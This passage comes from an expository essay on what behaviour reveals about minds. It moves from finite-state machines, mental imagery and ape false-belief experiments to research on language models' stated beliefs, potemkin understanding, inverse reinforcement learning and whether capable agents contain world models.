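where the odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and β is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. The two constants fix the level of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and how sharply its answers change there. If that level is one in three, a model that is 50% confident will say yes 67% of the time when β is 1, and 97% of the time when β is 5. These restrictions matter because, without them, a single number could encode any behaviour at all.

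After fitting the constants on some cases, they estimated *z* for new cases from a model's three probability judgements and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Adding a second number for each case did not detectably improve the predictions.

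A capable model's stated beliefs are a good guide to its decisions. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers together. Weaker models were more affected by wording, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

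However, each prompt repeated the details of the case, so a model's answers might agree because it assesses the same patient afresh each time, not because it keeps a belief about the patient. In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a single case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers given after the same reasoning also generally predicted one another better than answers given after different reasoning. So some of what Smolin and Wilder call belief belongs to a particular run of the model, as it would if each conversation created a separate agent.

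Dennett would ask for almost nothing beyond results like these. One number summarises many answers, and for the strongest models it still predicted well on a kind of problem and a wording that Smolin and Wilder hadn't used for fitting. A dispositionalist would accept the answers as part of what belief involves, but would want to see more of the rest. For example, someone who thinks that Jamie is the werewolf also watches Jamie, and is surprised if Jamie turns out to be innocent. Davidson would want a wider interpretation too, because Smolin and Wilder assumed that the models' words and numbers mean what ours do.

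Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. Block's machine could pass the same test with the right recordings, though no real model has room to store them. For a representationalist, the results mainly describe a state to look for inside the model, one that varies with *z* and controls both the stated probability and the decisions. If researchers instead found that separate states controlled the two and merely tended to agree, a representationalist could deny that the model had a single belief, while Dennett could still attribute one.

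## Can better tests separate minds that behave alike?

A teacher who sees only the answers to subtraction problems will never learn whether a child borrows or counts up, however many problems she sets. In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore worked out, for simple machines, when a longer test would reveal a hidden difference like this and when no test would. His paper, *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, deals with machines that have a finite number of internal states. The experimenter presses buttons and watches a display. The display depends only on the machine's current state, and that state and the button pressed determine the next state.

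### Two boxes that count

Suppose two boxes each have one button and a display that shows only whether the number of presses is even or odd. One box stores the number of presses modulo 2, which is the remainder after dividing by 2. The other stores it modulo 4.

| Presses so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the modulo 2 box | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State of the modulo 4 box | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
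| Display on both boxes | even | odd | even | odd | even | odd |

After two presses, the modulo 2 box is back in its starting state and the modulo 4 box isn't. But the boxes are behaviourally equivalent, so nobody can discover this by pressing the button. States 0 and 2 of the modulo 4 box have the same display, and so do the states they lead to.

A box's behaviour still reveals something about what is inside it. Moore proved that all machines with the same behaviour reduce to a single smallest machine when we merge the states that no experiment can tell apart, provided that some series of presses leads from any state to any other. For example, merging 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 turns the modulo 4 box into the modulo 2 box. So if we knew that a box would alternate for ever, we would know that its states fall into two groups and that each press moves it from one group to the other, though we wouldn't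 know how many states it had. A model that includes those two groups would match this part of the box's internal structure as well as its behaviour.

Of course, nobody can watch a box for ever. Moore also proved that, after any finite experiment on a machine, some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently in a further experiment. For example, a third box might alternate for a thousand presses and then stick at "even". Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 when someone enters those numbers. It seems to return whatever it receives, but for 6 it returns 126. It is calculating

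(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

and the long product is zero for the first five numbers.

### What a limit on the number of states makes possible

The box that sticks after a thousand presses needs about a thousand states to keep count, so an experimenter who knows that a box has only a few states can rule out that it is this one. Moore showed that if two machines with *n* states each ever behave differently, some experiment will reveal the difference within 2*n* − 1 displays, counting the one before the first press. For four states, that is seven displays, or six presses, so a one-button box that has at most four states and alternates for six presses will alternate for ever.

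With several buttons, the experimenter may need far more presses, but Moore gave an upper limit for that case too. He had to assume that the machine can still reach every one of its states after any press, because a button that jammed the machine would hide the rest of its behaviour.

Knowing that a box has at most two states would help us choose between the modulo 2 and modulo 4 boxes. A limit of four wouldn't, because both boxes meet it. A limit of this kind also excludes Block's lookup-table machine, which needs a separate state for every stage of every conversation.

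The limit on the number of states has to come from outside the experiment, and a useful one is hard to find for people. The human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. Even if each could only be on or off, the brain would have 2<sup>86,000,000,000</sup> possible states, and no test could be long enough. When a teacher decides after twenty problems that a boy subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, she is assuming his method is fairly simple, which is a much stronger assumption than that his brain is finite.

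Moore found another difficulty, even when the experimenter has the machine's complete design and only wants to know which state it started in. He described a machine with two buttons and four states, where states 1, 2 and 3 have the same display. One button takes states 1 and 3 to the same state, and the other does the same for states 1 and 2. If the machine starts in state 1, the experimenter's first press makes it impossible to rule out either state 3 or state 2, depending on the button. With two copies of the machine in the same starting state, the experimenter could press a different button on each and rule out both. Steffe's researchers had a similar difficulty with children who learned from the tasks meant to show what they already knew, and the researchers could not try a different task on an identical child.

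### Pictures or descriptions?

In the 1970s psychologists argued at length about how people picture things in their minds. In an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, people saw a tilted letter and had to decide whether it was normal or a mirror image. They took longer the further the letter was from upright. This seems to suggest that they turned a mental picture of the letter until it was upright, but some psychologists thought that the mind stores what we see as a set of abstract statements, like a description of the letter rather than a picture.

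In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that we could never decide between these theories from behaviour alone. His argument gives a method for turning either theory into the other.

Suppose the picture theory has three processes. *E* forms a picture from whatever the person sees, which we can call *S*. *T* changes one picture into another, for example by turning it. *D* produces an answer from the final picture. Now let *f* be a translation from pictures into descriptions that loses nothing, so that *f*<sup>−1</sup> recovers the original picture. A description theory can then use these processes:

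- *E*\* = form the picture, then translate it with *f*
- *T*\* = translate back with *f*<sup>−1</sup>, apply *T*, then translate with *f*
- *D*\* = translate back with *f*<sup>−1</sup>, then apply *D*

Each translation cancels the one before it, so the person gives the same answer:

*D*\*(*T*\*(*E*\*(*S*))) = *D*(*T*(*E*(*S*)))

Anderson used the tilted letters to show that the description theory needn't have pictures hidden in it. Suppose the picture is a grid of 1s and 0s, and the description lists the letter's lines, their lengths and the angles between them, along with the angle of the whole letter. Turning the picture by ten degrees changes many squares of the grid, but *T*\* only has to subtract ten from the angle of the whole letter. A letter tilted by 90 degrees takes nine steps on either theory, so if the steps are equally fast, the response times will be the same. Someone might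 object that a mind working with numbers could subtract all 90 degrees at once. Anderson replied that supposing the number changes slowly is no more arbitrary than supposing the picture turns slowly.

The recipe works only if the translation keeps every distinction the original theory uses. A description that left out which way the letter faces could not mimic the picture theory, because people relying on it could not tell an R from its mirror image.

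### Do timing and errors break the tie?

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem gives no reason to think behaviour can't distinguish rival theories. He denied that there must be a reversible translation between their states, and argued that a difference in representation can cause qualitative differences in performance.

Pylyshyn (1979), who favoured descriptions, agreed with Anderson that someone could easily devise a description theory that predicted the same response times for tilted letters. But he disagreed that evidence can never help decide between theories. According to Buller, he held that the main evidence for choosing between theories of mental processes is "relative complexity evidence". For example, if a theory implies that one task takes more steps than another, people should take longer to do it.

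In subtraction, for example, a child who counts up from the smaller number should be much quicker with 52 − 49 than with 52 − 19, because 49 is close to 52. A child who borrows should take about as long on both, since each needs one borrowing and two easy column differences. Mistakes also help distinguish the methods, because only a child who borrows can forget to reduce the next digit and so get an answer that is ten too high.

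We could still insist that a child who is slow with 52 − 19 borrows and then pauses, but our only reason to assume the pause would be to save the theory. The same problem affects Anderson's recipe when there is no shortcut like subtracting from an angle. Under the description theory, a mind must then translate, turn and translate back in the time that turning alone takes under the picture theory. Anderson admitted that he would have to assume faster processes, and said that only knowledge of the brain could exclude them. That makes them possible but gives us no reason to believe in them.

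Response times alone rarely show which mental process produced an answer. In an experiment by Saul Sternberg that Buller describes, people saw a list of one to six digits for 1.2 seconds. Two seconds later they saw a single digit and had to say whether it had been on the list. They took longer with longer lists, but the digit's position on the list made no difference. They seemed to check the whole list, even after finding the digit. This is good evidence against a search that stops at the right digit, though stopping would be more efficient. But people might also have compared all the digits at once, more slowly when there were more of them. Anderson mentions whether processing is one-at-a-time or all-at-once as another question that psychologists may be unable to settle.

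Buller argues that response times can favour one theory only if the kinds of step the theory describes correspond to kinds of brain process. Without that link, we can't infer that a method with more steps takes longer, because its steps might be quicker.

Errors can be just as open to interpretation. Pylyshyn had pointed out that when people forget part of a mental image, they tend to lose a meaningful part, such as a whole object, rather than an arbitrary patch. That seems to favour the theory that the mind stores images as descriptions. Anderson answered that the mind could instead store a scene as several overlapping pictures, each showing a meaningful part, and that people would then lose one picture at a time.

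### What survives of Anderson's argument

Anderson was right that we can't test a mental code by itself. We can't predict anything from "people think in pictures" until we specify what they do with the pictures, so an experiment always tests a code together with the processes that use it. These combinations needn't be equally credible, and Anderson didn't think they were. He accepted that simplicity and efficiency might help us choose between them.

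Anderson's best example comes from experiments in which people recognised polygons with 24 points as quickly as polygons with 6. Complexity did seem to slow people down when they compared verbal material. A theory with only one code could fit both results, but only if the mind had a faster method and didn't use it for words, which Anderson called "outrageously inefficient". He also had doubts about the polygon experiments, because the researchers had altered more points in the more complex polygons, so people could spot a change while remembering a smaller share of the shape. He thought better experiments with the same result might show that the mind has two codes, but not that one of them consists of pictures.

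Anderson's two theories may not disagree much. Buller calls two procedures weakly equivalent if they produce the same behaviour, and strongly equivalent if their intermediate states also correspond one to one and occur in the same order. Borrowing and counting up are only weakly equivalent, and so are the modulo 2 and modulo 4 boxes. Anderson's recipe produces strongly equivalent theories. In both theories of the tilted letter, a person goes through the same angles in the same order. Anderson agreed with people who felt that the difference between such theories was almost meaningless.

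There could still be a real difference in the brain, which might or might not contain something laid out like a picture. Anderson thought seeing this directly would settle the issue, but that nobody was likely to manage it. Brain scans later showed that imagining things often activates areas laid out like maps of the visual field. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn took this as support for picture-like representations, but Pylyshyn was still arguing with him in *Explaining mental imagery* (2003).

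### The logical problem in animal research

Studying whether animals understand other minds is doubly difficult, because researchers have to infer from an ape's behaviour whether the ape infers anything about minds from the behaviour of others.

In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed apes films in which a man saw someone hide an object but was away when it disappeared. As he came back to search for it, the apes tended to look where he would wrongly believe it was. They may have understood that he had a false belief, or they may have followed a rule that people search for things where they last saw them, without any idea of belief.

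The American psychologist Daniel Povinelli has raised this kind of objection against the whole field. Suppose a chimpanzee begs from a person who is facing her and ignores one whose back is turned. She may think that only the first person can see her, but she would have to infer that from which way each person is facing. She could instead use the direction of the face to predict who will give her food, without thinking about what anyone sees. Philosophers call this the logical problem. More careful experiments of the same sort can't solve it, because an ape that reads minds must also start from a visible cue, and a rule can always connect that cue to the behaviour.

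In 1998 the British psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a test to address this problem. An ape tries on two pairs of goggles that look the same from outside except for frame colour. She can see through one pair but not the other. She then meets two people, each wearing one of the pairs. She has never watched anyone act in either pair, so she can't have learned a rule about how their wearers behave. If she begs only from the person who can see, she must be using her own experience.

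Chimpanzees did badly in early versions of this test. They were no more likely to beg from a person in a see-through visor or mask, or to follow that person's gaze. They did better when competing for food. They tried to steal food from behind an opaque screen more often than from behind an identical-looking screen that they had previously seen through.

### Kano's test with a barrier

In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), Kano, Krupenye and colleagues combined Heyes's idea with the false-belief films. They tested 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans. Each ape spent about five minutes with a cloth barrier while an experimenter moved objects and food behind it, and had a short reminder on the day of the test. For 23 apes the cloth was opaque. For the other 24 it was a mesh they could see through up close. From a distance the two barriers looked the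 same.

Then all the apes watched the same kind of film. In it, a man watches a character in an ape costume hide an object in one of two boxes. The man hurries behind the barrier, with his legs still showing. The ape character moves the object to the other box, then takes it out and leaves with it. The man returns and reaches towards the space between the boxes for six seconds, while an eye tracker records where the watching ape looks.

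An ape should expect the man to try the first box if it thinks he saw nothing from behind the barrier, but it has no reason to expect him to try either box if it thinks he saw everything. Any rule about the man's visible behaviour gives the same prediction for both groups of apes, because he behaves the same way in front of both.

Kano and colleagues gave each ape a score:

(time looking at the first box − time looking at the other box) ÷ (total time looking at both)

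The opaque group favoured the first box more than the see-through group did. If the barriers had made no difference, a gap at least this large would have arisen by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.033). The opaque group also looked at the first box more than expected by chance (p = 0.019), while the see-through group showed no clear preference (p = 0.42).

This evidence is encouraging but not strong. Seventeen of the 47 apes looked at neither box during the reach, so the scores come from 13 apes in the opaque group and 17 in the see-through group. The researchers also recorded which box each ape looked at first, and found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.46). They switched from black barriers to white ones during the study, partly because a chimpanzee was afraid of the black one, and analysed only the white-barrier trials. Other researchers had struggled to get consistent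 results when they tested people with a similar sequence of events.

But the opaque condition repeated part of the 2016 experiment, with a similar result. When Kano and colleagues left out three apes that had already taken that version of the test, the remaining 11 had an average score of 0.52, which means they spent about 76% of their box-watching time on the first box.

### Did the apes attribute seeing?

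Heyes had raised doubts about a similar experiment in which 18-month-old infants wore either an opaque blindfold or a trick one that they could see through. Infants who had worn the trick blindfold might have found it less distracting when the actor put it on, and so been more likely to notice the object being taken away. Kano and colleagues checked for this in the apes and found that the two groups spent similar amounts of time looking at the barrier and the boxes at each stage of the film.

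A more difficult objection is that an ape might think only about lines of sight. She could learn that the barrier blocks the line between eyes and objects, and apply a rule she already has, that others search for an object where they last had a clear line to it, without knowing that anyone has an inner experience of seeing. Kano and colleagues accept that their experiment doesn't exclude this. They cite a later kind of test, in which chimpanzees gestured to people who could see them only in a mirror. A mirror lets someone see an object without looking straight towards it, so experimenters can use one to separate seeing from gaze direction.

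The line-of-sight explanation is much closer to mind-reading than the rule Povinelli had in mind. It requires an ape to learn from her own experience how a barrier affects her view, apply this to another individual, keep track of what that individual had in view, and use this to predict where they will search. An ape that does all this can fairly be said to have a concept of what others can see, even if the concept leaves out their inner experience.

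She might still have no concept of belief. The psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill have suggested that a simple system could record where someone last encountered an object and expect them to look there. Such a system would pass the barrier test, but it couldn't deal with mistakes about *what* something is, such as taking one object for another. Kano and colleagues recommend testing apes on such mistakes next.

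### Adding a new kind of observation

Two hypotheses are tied only relative to a particular set of observations and assumptions, and more observations of the same sort may not break the tie. Earlier experimenters had mostly varied what the ape saw people do. Heyes proposed varying what the ape herself had experienced.

Measuring electricity use might distinguish even the two counting boxes, whose displays always match. Suppose each box stores its count in small switches that use a little power whenever they flip. The modulo 2 box has one switch and flips it at every press. The modulo 4 box has two. If it counts in ordinary binary, its switches go from 00 to 01, 10, 11 and back to 00, so it flips one switch at the first press, two at the second, one at the third and two at the fourth. A meter would show it using more electricity than the modulo 2 box at every second press.

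But we would be assuming something about how the modulo 4 box was built. An engineer could make its switches go from 00 to 01, 11, 10 and back to 00, flipping exactly one switch each time. Both boxes would then give the same meter readings, and we would need to know more about the design or measure something else.

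## What must be assumed to recover concepts, beliefs and goals from behaviour?

Six presses can show that a one-button box will alternate for ever, but only if we already know that it has at most four states. People who infer concepts, goals or beliefs from behaviour also rely on prior assumptions that limit the possibilities. A teacher assumes that children make only certain kinds of mistake, and a shopkeeper assumes that customers mostly buy what they like. Researchers have worked out what some of these assumptions allow us to infer and what goes wrong without them.

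### Why do exams work for people?

An exam contains only a few of the possible questions about a subject, yet we take a good mark to mean that the pupil understands it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this is reasonable because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a teacher can detect it from one.

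Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a rule that sorts every relevant piece of text into correct and incorrect uses. Let *F* be the set of interpretations that people might have, and *f*\* the correct one. A set of questions is a keystone set if *f*\* is the only member of *F* that gives the right answer to all of them, and if removing any one question would leave at least one other member that does so too.

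Suppose that every child who can't subtract either takes the smaller digit from the larger or borrows without reducing the next digit. Then 52 − 38 is a keystone set by itself, because the first mistake gives 26 and the second gives 24, while the correct answer is 14. But if some children follow another wrong rule that happens to give 14, the teacher needs more questions. Even a good keystone set shows only that a child can subtract, not which method the child uses.

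If a language model misunderstands a concept in a way that no person does, it could still pass a keystone set designed for people. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They treated a correct definition as the initial evidence of understanding, since we usually trust that a person who can define a haiku knows what one is. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. But after giving a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time to write an example that met the researchers' requirements, and 40% of the time to edit one as asked. They also misclassified about 28% of examples, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In one case, GPT-4o explained the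 ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly identified them as not rhyming.

That case suggests that a model may have no consistent concept at all, which is worse than having a mistaken one. To check, the researchers asked models to write either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, with GPT-4o at 32% and o3-mini at about 2%. When a model often contradicts itself, no single interpretation fits all its answers, so it may have no stable misunderstanding to diagnose. VanLehn found something similar in pupils whose subtraction bugs came and went within a single test.

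The study shows that when these models defined a concept correctly, that did not guarantee they could use it correctly. It's less clear that every failure was a misunderstanding, because someone who knows what a haiku is can still miscount syllables. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood the concepts wouldn't fail in these ways, but they support this with examples rather than people's scores on the same tasks. The failure rates are also a poor guide to how often current models fail like this, because all the tested models date from 2024 or early 2025 and developers have since released much stronger ones.

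The argument about exams doesn't depend on the rates. To interpret a mark, we need to know how the candidate might go wrong, and we can't learn that from the mark. Teachers know how children go wrong because they have seen thousands of their mistakes, but nobody has comparable experience with a model released last week.

### What do actions show about goals?

A reward function assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and reinforcement learning trains an agent to make the total as large as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning is the reverse problem, which Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. We can copy an agent without knowing its reward function, but Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that we need the function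 to predict what the agent will do when circumstances change.

Suppose we know an agent's whole policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, and that this policy is optimal. A reward function that is zero for everything fits this policy. If nothing is worth more than anything else, no action is a mistake, so the zero reward fits any behaviour. We can exclude it by requiring that the agent's actions be strictly better than the alternatives, but many less obvious reward functions still fit.

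To construct one, give each state *s* any number Φ(*s*), called its potential. Then, whenever the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, add this to its reward:

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step it is delayed.

For example, a delivery robot makes two moves from a depot to a station, where its trip ends. It can go through a park or a market. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the market has a potential of 10, and everywhere else has a potential of zero.

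| Move | Original reward | Added | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to park | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Park to station | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Depot to market | 2 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 11 |
| Market to station | 4 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −6 |

The park route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under both reward functions. The market route is worth 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 under the original and 11 + 0.9 × (−6) = 5.6 under the new one. So the robot goes through the park either way, even though it only mildly likes reaching the market under the original function, and under the new one likes that more than anything else and strongly dislikes leaving.

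Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that adding such a term never changes which policies are optimal. Apart from multiplying rewards by a positive number, it is the only kind of change that preserves the optimal policies in every environment. If the council closes the park or opens a new road, the same route will still be optimal under both reward functions.

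Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how we want to use the reward function. Skalse and colleagues (2022) give a way to check this for a given use in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If we only want to predict the robot's routes, and its discount factor stays the same, we can use either function.

The two reward functions do lead to different routes if the robot is more impatient. With a discount factor of 0.5, the park route is worth 5 under both functions, while the market route is worth 4 under the original and 8 under the new one. The robot would therefore still go through the park under the original function but switch to the market under the new one.

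Cao and colleagues assume that the agent chooses partly at random but favours better actions, so that we can tell how much better one action is than another from how often the agent chooses each. If there are 10 states and 4 actions, the reward function consists of 40 numbers. The probabilities of the four actions add up to 1 in each state, so the agent's choices give us only 30 independent numbers, 10 too few to determine the reward. But Cao and colleagues prove that if we see agents with the same reward act under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, we can work out the reward except for a constant added to every number.

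Different environments help here because Cao and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action. A new road didn't help with the robot because its reward also depended on where it ended up. So whether extra evidence helps depends on what we assume about the form of the goal.

### Does Ben like chocolate?

All these results assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, apart from some randomness, but people often aren't. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what we can infer about someone's goals if we don't know how rational they are.

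They describe a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. We observe only the policy, *p*(*R*), and have to work out both *R* and *p* from it.

Suppose Ben always chooses chocolate ice cream over vanilla. Perhaps chocolate is worth 1 to him and vanilla 0, and he picks whichever is worth more. Or perhaps chocolate is worth −1 and vanilla 0, and he perversely picks whichever is worth less. He eats chocolate in both cases. In general, if −*p* is the planner that treats every reward function as *p* would treat its negative, then

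(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

The two minus signs cancel in every environment, so watching Ben in more of them won't help. Asking him won't help either if he chooses his words as he chooses his ice cream, because a Ben who hates chocolate would then say he loves it.

Scientists normally prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. But adding two minus signs to a program for one account of Ben turns it into a program for the other, so the two accounts are about equally simple.

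Some absurd accounts may even be simpler than the true one. We could say that Ben wants nothing and just follows a list of instructions, or that he wants to do exactly what he does and always succeeds. A program for either account would be only slightly longer than the shortest program for Ben's behaviour. No account that fits can be much shorter, since it has to produce that behaviour too.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of Ben would be longer because it has to describe his biases. In one experiment they discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account has to include the size of such effects. This is plausible, but they don't claim to prove it, because nobody has precisely defined a realistic account. Length also depends on the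 programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true account of Ben is one character long, so they have to assume a reasonable language.

A dispositionalist has a good answer to the perverse Ben. On Stalnaker's definition of desire, nobody could want vanilla and systematically pursue chocolate while fully aware of what he was doing. The minus signs would only change the notation, as when a company says that it minimises losses instead of maximising profits.

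This reply works less well against the account on which Ben wants whatever he does. On that account, a chess player who overlooks an attack and loses his queen wanted to lose it. To call the loss a mistake, we have to assume something about which goals chess players are likely to have, or which errors they are likely to make.

Armstrong and Mindermann also start from the fact that people constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. They conclude that people share assumptions about which goals are sensible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these go beyond both observation and a preference for simplicity. They call these normative assumptions and suggest giving machines a minimal set. Davidson's principle of charity is one such assumption. People sometimes disagree about what is rational, though, as they did over a puzzle about gambles in research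 that Armstrong and Mindermann cite. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

Researchers commonly assume, as Cao and colleagues do, that people's errors are random. But people make some errors repeatedly. If a player falls for the same trap in every game, an observer who expects only random errors will conclude that the player likes falling for it. Other researchers specify biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infer them together with the person's preferences.

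In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the person is trying to help the machine learn the goal. A cook teaching a robot a recipe, for example, might hold up the salt before adding it. The robot can learn more from each action if the cook is teaching, but it may read too much into what it sees if the cook is just making dinner.

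### What must a capable agent know?

We can also assume that we know an agent's goal and that the agent is good at achieving it, and ask what it must know about the world. Researchers call this knowledge a world model, though the term remains loosely defined (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). In the theorems below, it means a set of probabilities that describe either what will follow from each action or how things affect one another.

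*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses the example of a doctor who moves to a new ward where patients have had a treatment. Suppose she has to decide whether to isolate the ward, which is worthwhile only if more than 40% of the patients are infectious. She can't test them. All of them caught the disease, and nobody recovers without the treatment. We tell her what fraction have had the treatment.

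If she isolates the ward when fewer than three-quarters have had the treatment, and not when more have, she acts as though it cures 80% of those who take it. Eighty per cent of three-quarters is 60%, which leaves exactly 40% infectious. If her decisions are always the best possible, 80% must also be the true cure rate, so we can infer that rate from her decisions without observing any patients.

Richens and Everitt's proof generalises this idea. By varying the mixture of changes to the environment and finding where the best decision switches, an observer can work out the causes and probabilities of everything that affects how well the decision turns out, including things the agent can't observe.

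The model has to be causal because correlations aren't enough when something in the environment changes. A falling barometer usually precedes rain, but someone who knows only that correlation will take an umbrella even after seeing a child push the needle down. Knowing that barometers don't cause rain would prevent this mistake.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. The agent must choose optimally under every change to a single variable, provided the change doesn't depend on the other variables, and under every mixture of such changes. The agent is told what has changed, and the observer knows the agent's goal. The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that matter to it, just as isolating the ward doesn't change who has recovered. The best decision must also depend on the environment. Even then, there are exceptions, but only when the probabilities balance exactly.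 If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the observer can recover an approximate model, which may leave out weak causes.

The theorem assumes that the agent is told what has changed. This makes the agent's task easier, so whatever it needs to know in this case it also needs when it has to discover the change for itself.

### Agents with many goals

The 2024 theorem doesn't apply to an agent whose actions change the situation it will face next, as a robot's usually do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for such agents, provided they can pursue many goals in one environment, where each goal is a sequence of steps.

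Suppose we ask a robot to try the handle of a sticking door 100 times. Before it starts, it chooses between a red button, which means it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times, and a blue button, which means it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. If the door opens on 70% of tries, a good robot will press blue when *k* is low and red when *k* is high, switching at about 70. We can therefore infer the door's probability of opening from the value of *k* at which the robot switches buttons.

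Let *P* be the true probability that an action has a certain result, and *P̂* the estimate from the robot's choices. Let *n* be the largest number of steps in the goals it can handle. For each of these goals, the robot's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues proved that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If *P* is one half and the robot is perfect (δ = 0), goals of 51 steps are enough to estimate *P* to within 0.1. If the robot does only half as well as possible, the goals need 101 steps. Estimating *P* to within 0.01 with a perfect robot takes goals of 5,001 steps.

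The formula guarantees much less about rare events. With 51 steps and a perfect robot, the error for a one-in-a-thousand event could be about six times the event's probability. So a fairly capable agent may know almost nothing about an unlikely accident.

Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states don't change. The agent must also see the whole state and never choose at random. They tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's main assumption, but the method still recovered these probabilities with a low average error.

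*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or see only part of the environment. For agents that choose at random, the result requires the assumption that δ is below one half.

These theorems don't apply to some agents. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is optimal only at goals it must achieve with its next move, no method can use its choices to put any limits on the probabilities. We can infer a world model from the robot with the door because it has to compare long sequences of events.

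### Is the recovered model inside the agent?

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues say that a general agent's policy encodes a world model, which means that someone could calculate the model from the agent's choices. Their theorem is weaker than the title may suggest, because it doesn't imply that researchers would find a model if they looked inside the agent. They also don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan, or anything deeper about what the agent knows.

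The robot might store the number 0.7 and use it whenever it deals with the door. It might instead be a small version of Block's lookup-table machine, with a separate stored instruction for each value of *k*, such as "press blue for 69" and "press red for 70". Both designs would make the same choices, so both would contain a world model in the theorem's sense. But only the first has what a representationalist would call an internal representation of how often the door opens.

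No real robot could handle every goal by storing a separate instruction for each. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. The robot would have to work out most of its choices from something more compact. A model of the environment is a good candidate, but the theorem doesn't exclude a collection of shortcuts that give nearly the same choices.

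What the agent believes can also differ from the true probabilities. Richens and colleagues try to recover the truth about the environment, relying on the agent's success. Their method may miss some of what an agent knows if it plans badly. If we assume instead that the agent acts almost optimally given its own beliefs, the same method recovers the agent's own model, including its mistakes. But then we have assumed that the agent has such a model, which someone like Block would want us to show.

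### Predicting an agent somewhere new

Even if an agent acts on a model, we may not be able to identify that model from its behaviour so far. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far we can predict what such an agent will do in a new environment. They assume that it chooses the action that would turn out best on average if its causal model were right, and that we can measure the outcome it cares about. They also assume that it is "grounded", meaning that its model is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where we have observed it.

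In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI system chooses between treatments A and B. Doctors want to use it for patients who are also taking a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Only 40% of the patients seen so far had that blood pressure naturally. Two models can agree completely about all the patients seen so far but disagree about the effect of the second drug.

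| Patients who would be healthy | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients seen so far, by either model | 40% | 60% |
| Everyone on the second drug, by the first model | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone on the second drug, by the second model | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model will choose B for the new patients, and a system with the second will choose A. We can't tell which model a system has from anything it has done.

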